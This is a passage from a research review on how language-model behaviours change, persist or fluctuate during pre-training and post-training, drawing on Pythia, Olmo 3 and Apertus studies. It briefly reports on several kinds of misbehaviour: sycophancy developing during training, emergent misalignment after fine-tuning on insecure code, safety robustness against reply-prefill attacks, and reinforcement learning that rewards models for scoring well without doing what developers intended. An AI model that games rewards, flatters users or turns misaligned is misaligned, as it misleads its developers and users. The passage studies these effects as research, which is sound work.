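The larger gap is between Bayesian inference and gradient descent. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) notes that true Bayesian inference takes too much computing to be practical, so developers use gradient descent instead. A Bayesian learner compares all possible settings of the weights at once, while gradient descent moves from one setting to another nearby, so it may never reach the solution with the lowest free energy. Levine calls it "a central open question" whether the theory predicts which solutions gradient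 descent finds. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) says the theory has been verified for Bayesian learning in small models, but its connection to the stages of ordinary training is still a conjecture.

Speed matters in gradient descent in a way the formula leaves out. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains, in which the chances of each next symbol depend only on the current one. Here too, a network can memorise the training chains or use a general strategy, in this case counting which symbols have followed the current one so far. Networks trained on fewer than about 94 chains went on to memorise them without ever learning to count, while networks trained on more suddenly learned to count. Of 64 runs with exactly 94 chains,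 some learned to count early and others never did.

The team then slowed the learning of the part that counts pairs, without changing what the network could compute, and the number of chains needed for the jump roughly doubled. When they sped up memorising by telling the network which chain it was seeing, the number rose about tenfold. The slowed networks had the same possible solutions as the unmodified ones, with the same loss and complexity, so the trade-off alone cannot explain the difference, but a race can.

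Wurgaft and colleagues kept the trade-off but adapted it to ordinary training. They assumed that evidence builds up more slowly than in proportion to the amount of training, because the loss of real networks falls along a power law. In their formula, the logarithm of the odds in favour of memorising is

γ·N^(1−α)·ΔL − ΔK^β

N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much memorising reduces the loss. The last term penalises memorising for its extra complexity, which they estimated by compressing the code and data for each strategy with standard software. They fitted α, β and γ to the networks' predictions; this α is unrelated to the one in the toy loss. In linear regression, the fitted formula explained 97% of the variation in the networks' outputs on average.

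Under this formula, a small saving delays replacement much more than under the free-energy formula. If α were 0.5, for example, making the saving ten times smaller would delay the switch a hundredfold, rather than about twelvefold. The exact delay in a language model is unknown, but this formula makes it more plausible that a training run could end before the replacement happens. The same study found that wider networks switched to memorising more readily, as if they were penalised less for complexity, so results from small networks may overstate how long a simple strategy would last in a large one.

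### Why some replacements never came

The free-energy formula implies that memorising should eventually win for any finite number of tasks, because it always saves at least a little loss. Yet in the runs with 362 or more tasks, it never did. Carroll and colleagues considered four reasons and could not settle on one:

- The network may be too small to memorise that many tasks accurately enough to beat ridge regression. Smaller networks did stop switching at slightly lower numbers of tasks, which gives this some support.
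- The runs may have been too short. But with 182 and 256 tasks, the networks were best at new tasks after only 25,000 to 30,000 of the 150,000 steps, so they had plenty of time left to change.
- The networks may have become less able to change. In earlier experiments on similar networks, many weights in some components shrank towards zero at about this stage.
- Gradient descent may simply follow different rules from Bayesian inference.

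Gibson's team favours limited capacity as the explanation for their own results. With more than 94 chains, networks learned to count pairs and, if the number of chains was not too high, later switched to memorising. The delay before the switch grew roughly as 1/(K₂ − K)², where K is the number of chains and K₂ is a second threshold, so halving the distance to K₂ made the delay about four times longer. Gibson and colleagues suggest that above K₂ a network cannot reliably store and retrieve the chains, so it will keep counting indefinitely. By contrast, Wurgaft and colleagues saw a slow drift towards memorising even with a large variety of tasks. If a run shows no visible switch, the behaviour could therefore be an equilibrium or be fading very slowly.

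The number of tasks may not matter most. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* breaks the memorising solution for linear regression into increasingly complicated terms. The early terms depend only on the average and spread of the training tasks, and together approximate ridge regression. Later terms depend on finer details of the particular tasks. A network that learns the terms in order will generalise first and memorise later, even if it has no separate competing parts. This sequence appeared in simple models that cannot develop new internal features and so cannot build competing strategies like those in Singh's network.

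The same study then tested the idea on 12-layer transformers, each trained on 256 tasks. It adjusted the tasks to weaken one of the finer details, a measure of how often extreme values occur. Weakening it to 30% of its usual strength delayed memorising, and removing it kept the network close to ridge regression for the whole run. In one of the simple models, four carefully chosen tasks produced nearly perfect generalisation that lasted for a billion training samples, though the theory predicts that the model would eventually memorise the four tasks with further training.

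## What evidence suggests that late training changes little?

Language models learn much of their word prediction and grammar early in training, and those skills change slowly after that. In the Pythia models, predictions changed about a sixth as much per 1,000 steps in the last third of training as in the first. Separate runs of the larger models also grow more alike, and some internal mechanisms keep doing the same job while their parts change. This is good evidence that more training would not soon erase most of a finished model's everyday predictions, but much weaker evidence about rare behaviours and about dispositions such as a tendency to flatter users.

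### Smaller changes in predictions

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two models' predictions differ. For a single context it is

KL(p, q) = Σ p(x) · log₂(p(x) / q(x))

Here p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities that the two models give to x as the next token, and the sum covers every possible token. The result is zero if the models agree exactly. Suppose only two tokens are possible and p gives them 90% and 10%. If q gives them 80% and 20%, the KL divergence is about 0.05 bits. If q gives them 10% and 90%, it is about 2.5 bits.

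In *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) followed Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion weights through training. They recorded the probability each checkpoint gave to each of 10,000 passages, and used the differences to estimate the KL divergence between checkpoints in bits per byte. A byte is roughly one letter of English. For comparison, they estimate that the text has about 0.71 bits of unpredictability per byte.

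| Models compared | Median KL divergence (bits per byte) |
|---|---|
| Checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, last 50,000 steps | 0.011 |
| Checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, first 50,000 steps | 0.067 |
| Finished models with different random seeds | 0.12 |
| Models before and after fine-tuning | 0.40 |
| Models before and after rounding the weights to 8 bits | 0.44 |
| Finished models of different sizes | 0.48 |

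The figures for fine-tuning and rounding come from popular models other than Pythia. Developers often round a model's weights to make it cheaper to run. By this measure, rounding changes a typical model about 40 times as much as 1,000 late training steps change Pythia.

But 1,000 steps adds 10% more data at step 10,000 and only 1% at step 100,000. Because each doubling of the data brings a smaller gain in loss, it is fairer to compare how much the model changes per doubling. For the 410-million-weight model, 1,000 steps changed predictions by 0.069 bits per byte at step 10,000 and by 0.023 at step 100,000. Doubling the data takes ten such intervals from step 10,000 and a hundred from step 100,000. If the changes simply added up, they would total 0.69 bits per byte for the earlier doubling and 2.3 for the later one, so late training would change the model more.

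Kishino's team found partial evidence that late training changes a model's predictions little. Between steps 120,000 and 130,000, the KL divergence from the checkpoint at step 120,000 grew roughly in proportion to t^0.2, where t is the number of steps since that checkpoint, so ten times as many steps multiplied the divergence by only 1.6. The weights kept moving, and their squared distance from that checkpoint grew almost in proportion to t, as in a random walk. For the 410-million-weight model, the exponent for the divergence was 0.15. If that pattern held for 100,000 steps, the later doubling would change predictions by about 0.05 bits per byte, less than half the difference between two seeds.

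It is uncertain whether this would hold, because 10,000 steps from step 120,000 adds only 8% more data, and a slow drift is hard to see over such a short stretch. If random fluctuations produced a KL divergence of 0.010 bits per byte between any two late checkpoints, and a steady drift added 0.001 for every 1,000 steps, the total would be 0.011 after 1,000 steps and 0.020 after 10,000. That growth is within the range the team measured. After 100,000 steps the total would be 0.11, about the difference between two runs with different seeds. Comparing Pythia at steps 71,000 and 142,000 would directly measure the change over a doubling of training.

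The learning rate complicates the comparison too. On a cosine schedule that ends at a tenth of its peak, like Chinchilla's, the rate averages about five times higher over the first 50,000 of 143,000 steps than over the last 50,000. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so a fivefold drop in the rate could reduce it about 25-fold. The measured KL divergence fell only sixfold, so smaller updates alone could explain why predictions changed less late in the run.

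### Agreement between runs

If runs with different starting weights and data orders arrive at the same predictions, the training probably favours those predictions. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared five Pythia runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. They measured the average KL divergence between runs on 4,662 tokens of held-out text and found that it changed in four phases during training.

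| Training steps | Similarity between runs | State of the models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Almost constant | All tokens still about equally likely |
| 16 to 256 | Rises sharply | Predictions match overall word frequencies |
| 256 to 2,000 | Falls sharply | Models begin to use context, each in its own way |
| 2,000 to the end | Rises slowly | In-context learning improves from about the start of this phase |

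The loss fell throughout, so between steps 256 and 2,000 the runs improved while becoming less alike. After step 2,000, the larger models grew more alike more quickly, while the smallest hardly did so and ended about as different from one another as they started. The runs also agreed much more on common words and on function words, such as "the" and "of", than on nouns and verbs. For rare words, they ended less alike than they began.

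This supports stability only above a certain size. Released models are far larger than 410 million weights, so the trend is encouraging, but Kishino's team found the opposite trend in the exponents it measured, which rose from 0.15 at 410 million weights to 0.33 at 6.9 billion. This means that the larger models' predictions moved further late in training. One possible reason is that every Pythia model was trained on the same 300 billion tokens, which is about 730 tokens per weight for the smaller model and 43 for the larger one, so the larger model was probably further from convergence.

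Agreement between training runs cannot show that a behaviour will last. Fehlauer and colleagues found that similarity between runs rose fastest while the runs were learning to match word frequencies, a stage they all later left. Michaelov and colleagues found the same early phases in the larger models they tested.

### Benchmark answers across fifty runs

The repeat runs come from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which adds nine runs to the original one at each of the five sizes, for fifty in all. The paper compares answers to multiple-choice questions using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. On questions with four equally popular answers, a kappa of 0.5 means two models choose the same answer 62.5% of the time.

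Agreement between runs, measured by kappa, peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, probably because the models all favoured the same wrong answers at first. It fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. Longer training did not make the runs agree more on these questions, although average accuracy was similar in nearly all runs of the same size.

The team also compared each checkpoint with the final one from the same run. This kappa reached about 0.5 by step 1,000, stayed there until step 10,000, and then rose until the end, which they interpret as models settling on their answers. But the curve would also rise for a model whose answers never settled, because kappa must equal 1 at the last checkpoint and checkpoints close together in time resemble each other.

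The evidence from inside the models is better. The team trained probes to read seven kinds of information, such as parts of speech and sentiment, from the models' internal states. By step 10,000, 7% of the way through training, the probes' accuracy was close to its final level on most tasks, except in the smaller models. This matches what *Subspace Chronicles* found for BERT-type models. The internal states kept changing more and more slowly, but the rate of change roughly followed the learning rate, so the slowdown cannot show whether they had converged.

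Two of the fifty runs, both with 410 million weights, had sudden jumps in loss and ended with unusually low scores. Statistics of their weights looked abnormal long before the scores fell, but the team could not reliably predict the final scores of runs at this size without data from at least the first 120,000 of the 143,000 steps. Kishino's team left both runs out of their analysis. Fehlauer's sample includes one of them, which may make models of this size look less alike than they usually are.

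### Circuits that outlast their parts

A model's scores could stay stable while the way it reaches its answers changes. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for such changes by studying circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. A circuit is the smallest part of a network that can do a task almost as well as the whole network, which here meant at least 80% of the full performance. To check a circuit, the researchers feed misleading signals to everything outside it and see whether the network still gives the same answer.

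They used four simple tasks: the Mary and John task described earlier, matching a pronoun to a name, matching a verb to its subject, and completing a date so that a war ends after it begins. Once a model had learned a task, it rarely got much worse at it. Only the smallest model declined markedly, on matching verbs to subjects.

Individual attention heads did change function. In the 160-million-weight model, one head began copying the correct name to the output after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Near the end of training, the main head for continuing sequences, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", lost that function just as another head took it over, and the model's performance held steady.

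For the Mary and John task, the team also checked whether the method stayed the same. At the end of training, some heads detect the repeated name, others use that information to turn attention away from it, and a last group promotes the remaining name. For each stage, the researchers measured the effect of disabling the responsible heads and divided it by the effect of disabling every part that could have contributed. The ratios were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that promote the right name, and they stayed stable from the time the circuit formed until the end of training.

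Of all the evidence for stability, this comes closest to the definition of an equilibrium behaviour, because training restored the function after a part was lost. However, the researchers did not cause these losses, and they leave open how the network compensated for them. The tasks are also easy, and the training text rewards the right answer throughout, so nothing in the training would favour losing the skill. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks may allow more than one method. In the two-layer network that Singh's team analysed, half of the mechanism kept its function while the strategy changed from using the prompt to using memory.

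### Early forks in training

The idea that early training fixes the outcome comes in large part from *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019). The researchers trained an image classifier for a number of steps, made two copies, and finished training the copies on the same images in different random orders. Then they checked for linear mode connectivity, Kirk's indicator. If the error rate hardly rose along the straight line between the copies' final weights, the copies had ended in the same region.

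When the copies split at the very start, networks in the middle of the line between them did no better than guessing, except for one very small design. The rise in error disappeared when the copies split later, after 1.5% to 3% of training on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures, and after 16% to 20% on the much larger ImageNet. Late splits also leave the copies less time to drift apart, so the team repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments with a full-length run after each split and got the same results.

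Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, gave both copies identical data and slightly changed the weights of one copy. At the start of training, altering a single weight could send the copies to different regions. The effect was much weaker only 0.5% of the way through, and image classifiers kept becoming more stable for the rest of the run. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) reports that loss can stay low along the line between two copies while the loss surface curves more sharply in the middle, which tends to keep the copies apart. These curvature barriers still appear when copies split too late to have a loss barrier between them, so a network's final region is still being narrowed down after the point that Frankle's team identified.

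The evidence from language models is more mixed. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint as usually staying in the same region of weight space, which is why engineers can often average their weights. But Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned MultiBERT checkpoints from steps 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million, and on two of the five tasks the copies from the last checkpoint ended furthest apart. More pre-training also reduced stability in some tests of OLMo on mathematics problems. These results contradict Kirk's expectation that longer pre-training would make fine-tuning more consistent. Which region a model ends up in can affect its behaviour. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) found that fine-tuned models in separate regions often handled unfamiliar sentences differently, despite doing equally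 well on familiar ones.

Even when the copies end in the same region, the experiment shows only that the order of the data no longer matters much, not that the model has stopped changing. In Wen's river valley picture, both copies can settle in the same valley and continue downstream together. If a behaviour were going to fade at a certain point, it would fade in both.

### What these measurements miss

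Averages can hide changes in individual predictions. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) slightly changed the weights of a 77-million-parameter model at step 2,000 of 5,000, then continued training both versions on the same data. After 1,000 more steps, the two versions' top predictions for the next token differed in about 27% of cases, but their average loss was nearly the same. In a similar experiment, 28 of 200 answers on a test of physical common sense changed, but accuracy stayed at exactly 56%. Many predictions are close to a tie, so switching them barely affects the loss, and newly correct answers offset newly wrong ones. The same experiment at step 4,000 changed only 1% to 1.5% of top predictions, and the figure for a model with about 1.5 billion parameters was 2.3%. The study therefore supports late stability, but it also shows that loss and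 accuracy are poor measures of it.

KL divergence catches such changes better because differences on separate tokens do not cancel, but it can still miss a rare behaviour. Suppose a habit affects one token in 1,000, and training reduces the probability of the habitual choice from 95% to 5% in favour of a single alternative. The KL divergence on that token is 3.8 bits. With about four bytes per token, the average over all the text is 0.001 bits per byte. This is less than a tenth of the ordinary change over 1,000 late steps, so the model could lose the habit completely without visibly changing the curve.

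The studies are also less independent than they seem, because Kishino, Fehlauer, van der Wal and Tigges and their respective colleagues all relied mainly on Pythia. Their results therefore share one design, one collection of text and one kind of learning-rate schedule. The first stage of Olmo 3 32B's training used about 18 times as many tokens as Pythia's training. *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (2025) reports that benchmark scores for a 13-billion-weight model from another project still fluctuated over the last fifth of the checkpoints.

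No run can show what would have happened after it ended, and a larger suite would not remove this most basic limit. The earlier Omniglot runs, for example, ended before in-context learning had peaked, so they gave no sign that it would fade.

The evidence for stability is therefore strongest for predicting ordinary words, following common grammatical rules and answering standard benchmark questions. These tests rarely make two cues point to different answers, as Singh's team did by swapping labels, so a model could change which cue it relies on with little effect on its scores.

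Dispositions have had even less attention in this work. The closest example is the gender-bias tests in *PolyPythias*. A strong preference for male words appeared suddenly between steps 100 and 1,000, but results varied so much that van der Wal and colleagues suspected the tests were unreliable.

*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) directly examines one disposition, how readily a model gives way under pressure from a user. During the pre-training of OLMo, Apertus and SmolLM3 models, the questions on which a model gave way most at one checkpoint poorly predicted those at the next. In two K2-Horizon models, the pattern across questions persisted between checkpoints late in pre-training, but it predicted little about the finished models. In the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3, most of the final pattern came from post-training, which none of the evidence for stability covers.

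## Do behaviours keep shifting after the loss curve flattens?

Some behaviours keep shifting after the loss curve flattens, and not always in one direction. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Jiaxin Wen and three colleagues tested large models on questions where a superficial pattern suggests one answer and the task requires another. They report that the models kept switching suddenly between the two kinds of answer, or "mode-hopping", for trillions of tokens while the loss and ordinary benchmark scores looked steady.

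### Questions with a tempting wrong answer

The team used public checkpoints from two model families. Olmo 3, with 7 or 32 billion weights, has hundreds. Apertus, a Swiss family with 8 or 70 billion weights, has a little over 40. If 20 tokens per weight is compute-optimal, the training data ranged from about 9 times the optimal amount for Olmo 3 32B to about 90 times for Apertus 8B. The team left out the later stages of training, in which developers change the data.

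In one test, the prompt lists solved sums whose answers count upwards: 8 − 7 = 1, 1 + 1 = 2, 192 − 189 = 3. It ends with an unsolved one, 68 − 60. The model answers 8 if it does the subtraction and 4 if it continues the count. The full test has 494 questions, each with 32 solved sums in the prompt. Scoring compares the probabilities of the two candidate answers, so chance performance is about 50%.

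Olmo 3 32B scored 81% after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. At the middle checkpoint it preferred the counting answer on every question, although it had been trained on only about 1% more text than at the first.

The other tests work in a similar way:

| Test | Tempting answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| The examples label good reviews "negative" and bad ones "positive" | "Positive" for a good review | "Negative" |
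| Every solved algebra problem has the answer 83 | 83 | 16, for −25 = −41 + a |
| All the example statements are obviously true or obviously false | "False" for "A day on Mercury lasts longer than a year on Mercury" | "True" |
| A bat and a ball cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball | The ball costs $0.10 | The ball costs $0.05 |

A sixth test gives the model about 90 to 100 harmless-looking facts about an unnamed historical figure, then asks who the person is and what else is true of them. From 2 trillion tokens onwards, Olmo 3 32B identified Hitler about 90% of the time. On questions that needed a further step, such as naming his doctor, its accuracy swung between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints. The test has only five questions for each historical figure, so a few changed answers could produce a swing that large.

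The smaller Olmo model was steadier on some tests only because it kept failing them. When the examples in a letter-counting test all had the same answer, it scored near 0% throughout training. On the bat-and-ball problem, it mostly kept giving the intuitive answer, while the 32-billion-weight model began switching after long training. Larger models gave the correct answer more often overall, but they switched on harder tasks.

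### Could it be noise?

Accuracy stayed stable on ten common datasets, including some of the same reviews with their normal labels. If the evaluations were simply noisy, these scores would have swung too. The datasets are a good control because their prompts differ from the unstable ones mainly in whether the labels conflict with what the model has already learned.

Other researchers have found results on ordinary tests less steady. *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* tracks individual questions through the training of a 13-billion-weight model, whose answers to many of them kept switching between right and wrong well past the early phase. Across seven model sizes, larger models were not reliably steadier. Ettinger and colleagues dropped BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, from their evaluations of Olmo 3 because models usually oscillated between favouring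 the more common answer and the less common one.

Mode-hopping may therefore be an extreme form of a familiar instability. Every prompt in the counting test can trigger the same mistake, so a modest shift in how prone the model is to making it could flip hundreds of answers together. That would help explain the large swing, though the change in the model's answers would still be real.

Accuracy can also exaggerate a small change, because it jumps when one answer's probability gradually overtakes another's. The team checked the difference between the probabilities of the correct and tempting answers and found the same switching.

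Another possibility is that the weights fluctuate at every step, so a checkpoint captures them at a random moment. To test this, the team restored an Olmo 3 32B checkpoint with the saved state of its training software and trained it for one more step on random training text. At learning rates up to 0.01, about 17 times the highest rate in the original run, the model's probabilities barely changed. This rules out fluctuation from one step to the next, but not a drift that builds up over the roughly 2,400 steps between the checkpoints in the counting example.

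If the weights were moving around a stable centre, the average of several checkpoints should be close to it. Averaging five consecutive checkpoints made the swings on the counting tests smaller but did not remove them. *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* averaged up to 20 neighbouring checkpoints on ordinary benchmarks, and averaging more checkpoints generally gave steadier scores, so five may be too few to show how much averaging could reduce mode-hopping.

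### Competition for capacity

Jiaxin Wen's team suggest that behaviours keep shifting because a network has limited capacity, and general methods have to compete for it with the shallow ones learned earlier. The text in each stretch of training may determine which kind the model uses.

Their best evidence is an experiment on training data. They identified which stretches of text in the original run had moved Olmo 3 32B towards subtraction and which towards counting. Then they continued training an intermediate checkpoint on one kind of text, the other kind, or a random selection. The model kept switching when trained on random text, but became stable in the intended direction when trained on either chosen kind. The team describe this as a small preliminary experiment, and it covers only one test.

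It is puzzling that the text should matter so much, because it arrives in random order and neighbouring stretches have almost the same overall composition. Even the smallest source in Olmo 3's training mix, Wikipedia and Wikibooks, would vary little between stretches. It supplies 4.24 million of the 3.87 billion documents, so a stretch of 20 billion tokens would contain about 14,300 of them, and chance would typically change that number by less than 1%. If the text determines the outcome, either a few unusual documents must have a large effect or the two methods are so evenly matched that tiny differences are enough to change it.

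Nobody has yet identified the competing parts of the network. An earlier blog version of the paper described the two modes as "distinct algorithms implemented by distinct circuits", but the paper's abstract omits this phrase. The blog's abstract also said the data "decides" which circuits win, while the paper's abstract says it "may decide".

Checkpoints also don't generalise uniformly well or badly across tasks. Those that did well with swapped labels on one set of film reviews did only somewhat better than others on a second set (a correlation of 0.43), and results for sentiment were almost unrelated to results for topics. Correlations were higher in the larger models. Paraphrasing a set of reviews barely changed the checkpoints at which the model switched between good and bad generalisation, so the switches depend on the particular tempting wrong answer.

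These reversals are hard to reconcile with the free-energy formula, which suggests that a simple solution gives way once and for all to a complex one. The team tried to predict generalisation from several measures of a checkpoint's complexity, but did not try the local learning coefficient. The best average correlations were between 0.35 and 0.56, but even a random measure reached about 0.4 when the team chose the best layer of the network after seeing the results. Checkpoints that generalised well could be simple or complex.

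### Breakthroughs under a smooth curve

The average loss can hide lasting changes as well as reversible ones. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) looks for sudden improvements that cancel out or blur together in that average. Its method, POLCA, tracks the loss on each example separately and estimates how much of each change came from the weights moving in each of several directions. It then groups examples whose loss changed at the same time along the same direction.

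One test of POLCA used a network with 9 million weights that learned to add three-digit numbers. The average loss levelled off at about step 1,000. Grouping digits by their ordinary loss curves revealed no breakthroughs after that point, but 35.5% of the groups found with POLCA had one. In one POLCA group, 97% of the digits required carrying a 1, compared with 51% in the best group from ordinary loss curves. So a model can learn parts of a skill suddenly without a visible change in the loss curve.

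In a second network, with 40 million weights and trained on Wikipedia, the loss along one direction on noun phrases that rename something ("Paris, the capital") moved opposite to the loss on similar-looking phrases, such as items in a list. This resembles competition between two uses of the same weights. But Kangaslahti and colleagues discarded directions that did not reduce the loss overall, to filter out oscillation, so their method would tend to miss mode-hopping. They also tested only small networks.

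### What the stopping date can change

To see whether the switches matter after post-training, Jiaxin Wen's team picked two Olmo 3 32B checkpoints, one that did consistently well on their tests (4.5 trillion tokens) and one that did consistently badly (4.9 trillion). They gave both the same further training:

- After training on mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the later one 29.8%.
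- After general training that included 1,000 safety examples among 50,000, they tested whether the models stayed safe when an attacker wrote the first words of the reply. The earlier checkpoint scored 53% for robustness and the later one 21%.

The 4.5-trillion-token checkpoint also beat several nearby checkpoints and the final checkpoints of both pre-training and mid-training, the next stage. The extra training improved results on tasks like those in post-training, but not on these two tests.

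The safety gap is large, but the GPQA gap is less certain. The main version of GPQA has only 448 questions, so the difference between two models' scores has a standard error of about three points. The team also chose the two checkpoints because they were extremes, so a typical pair would probably differ less. Their attempt at reinforcement learning failed when the model's reasoning became very short, so the results cover only training on example answers.

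The team also tested for emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow fault makes it misbehave more widely. They fine-tuned many checkpoints on the same insecure code and measured how much this changed the probability each gave to harmful answers to everyday questions. Some checkpoints became more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the direction changed repeatedly across the original training run.

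*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment depended heavily on minor properties of the fine-tuning data. For example, differences in response length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models at once. Jiaxin Wen's team used the same data for every checkpoint and averaged over four random seeds, so such differences cannot explain the changes of sign. Still, when an effect is close to zero, a small error can change its sign.

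A steady trend can also make a later checkpoint worse after post-training. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) applied instruction tuning to checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an older Ai2 model with about a billion weights. Afterwards, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2% worse on several benchmarks than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, although it had been better before the tuning. On some benchmarks it did no better than a checkpoint with half as much training.

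They explain this by growing sensitivity. When they added the same amount of random noise to the weights of small models, those trained for longer lost more of their ability to predict text. A simplified network shows why. It learns features one at a time, from strongest to weakest. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ², but later noise in the weights then adds damage of cσ, where c depends on the size of the network and the amount of noise. Suppose c is 0.8:

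| Feature strength | Loss removed by learning it | Damage from later noise | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 2.4 | 6.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.4 | −0.15 |

Learning the third feature improves the model as it stands but makes it worse once something disturbs the weights, as fine-tuning does.

Springer and colleagues point out that the OLMo-1B comparison is flawed because the learning rate was lower at the later checkpoint. They removed this difference in models with 15 to 90 million weights by lowering the rate to zero in every run, and the sensitivity still grew. They did not see the decline in OLMo-7B up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 tokens per weight. Olmo 3 32B had only about 150 tokens per weight at 4.9 trillion tokens, so growing sensitivity is unlikely to explain its weaker checkpoint, though the two studies used different post-training.

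### Would learning-rate decay settle the switches?

A final reduction in the learning rate might make neighbouring checkpoints give the same answers, or it might preserve whichever answer the model was most likely to give at the time. Existing runs give only partial evidence about its effect.

Olmo 3's learning rate was already falling while the switches continued. The planned schedule put it at a little over 70% of its peak at 2.17 trillion tokens and roughly 20% at 4.5 trillion. After post-training, the final pre-training checkpoint, where the rate was about 10% of its peak, did worse than the 4.5-trillion-token checkpoint. So gradual decay did not bring the model to its best state, though this doesn't show whether the switching had stopped.

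Apertus looks like a better test, though an imperfect one. *Apertus* (2025), the models' technical report, describes a learning rate held constant until 13.5 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens, then lowered to a tenth of its peak. The developers also switched to higher-quality text at that point, so a change in behaviour could come from either. The just over 40 checkpoints are also hundreds of billions of tokens apart on average, too far to catch a switch as brief as the one in Olmo 3.

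A cleaner experiment would take the Olmo 3 checkpoints at 2.17, 2.19 and 2.21 trillion tokens and lower the learning rate to zero from each. If all three then subtracted correctly, the high learning rate would explain the failure at 2.19 trillion. If they still differed, the stopping point would matter even after the learning rate had been lowered to zero. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses this design for another purpose, decaying the learning rate separately from several checkpoints of a 1-billion-weight model, over 5 billion tokens each, before post-training. At 5 billion tokens each, the three Olmo runs would together use about 0.3% as many tokens as the original pre-training.

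Decaying the learning rate can also make a model perform worse after fine-tuning. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* compares schedules for a model with 8 billion weights. Keeping the rate constant gave a pre-training loss 0.127 higher than the best decaying schedule, but an average score 1.1 points higher after instruction tuning. The study found that decay leaves models in sharper regions, where the same change to the weights raises the loss more. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, report something similar for a model with 60 million weights. Decay over the last 20% of training gave the lowest loss, but with decay over only the last 5%, the model forgot less when fine-tuned on code. So even if decay stopped the switches, post-training might restart them more easily.

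### Neither transient nor at equilibrium

A behaviour that keeps coming and going under the same training is better described as *fluctuating* than as transient or equilibrium behaviour. It is not transient, because it returns after it disappears, and it is not an equilibrium behaviour, because the same training does not maintain it. Ecologists have a closely similar model, in which random disturbances push a population back and forth between two levels.

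When a behaviour keeps shifting like this, what users get depends on when training stops. Two developers could follow the same recipe, stop 20 billion tokens apart and release models that answer the counting questions in opposite ways.

The frequency of a fluctuating behaviour may still be stable. If a model subtracts correctly at 70% of late checkpoints, and longer training does not change that share, the share is at equilibrium even though the model's answers still change between checkpoints. Measuring the share takes many closely spaced checkpoints.

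Jiaxin Wen's team found that models tended to generalise more often as training went on, so some of the shallow answers could be gradually disappearing even as the models switch back and forth. Their tests deliberately set two strong tendencies against each other, and the same models were stable on the ten ordinary datasets. We don't know how many of the behaviours people care about involve such evenly matched tendencies.

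## Does post-training also stop partway?

Post-training also stops partway, though often for a different reason than pre-training. Training on more fresh text keeps improving a text predictor, so developers end pre-training when the gains no longer justify the cost. Too much post-training can make the model worse at what its developers wanted, so they may stop early to keep a behaviour that further training would destroy.

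### What ends each stage

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce example answers. It works like pre-training on a much smaller set of text, and developers usually make a few passes over the examples while watching a held-out score. Experiments with *EvoLM*, a suite of over 100 models with 1 or 4 billion weights, show why they don't make more. When a 1-billion-weight model was fine-tuned on 100,000 maths questions with answers, its accuracy on other maths problems rose until about 8 passes and then levelled off. Its accuracy on questions about code, logic, tables and common sense peaked after 2 to 4 passes and then declined. A model released after three passes would therefore have some general skill that further passes would remove. In single passes over larger sets, of up to 400,000 examples, maths accuracy kept rising while the other scores fluctuated and sometimes fell, so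 repetition was not the only cause of the decline.

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better than the other. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method, the loss on a pair is

loss = ln(1 + e^(−g))

Here g measures how far training has raised the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one since the stage began. The loss is 0.69 when g is 0, 0.13 when g is 2 and 0.007 when g is 5. It never reaches zero, so unless some pairs contradict each other, training can keep increasing g indefinitely. Developers have to choose when to stop, either by limiting the number of passes over the data or by monitoring a score on held-out data.

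In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each prompt and a reward function scores them. Training then makes answers more likely if they scored above the group's average and less likely if they scored below it, in proportion to the difference. If 4 of 16 answers are right and each right answer scores 1, the average is 0.25, so the difference is +0.75 for right answers and −0.25 for wrong ones. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Learning on a prompt therefore stops once the model always succeeds. The whole run ends when the budget runs out, when a held-out score levels off, or when the model starts scoring well without doing what the developers wanted.

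### Reward over-optimisation

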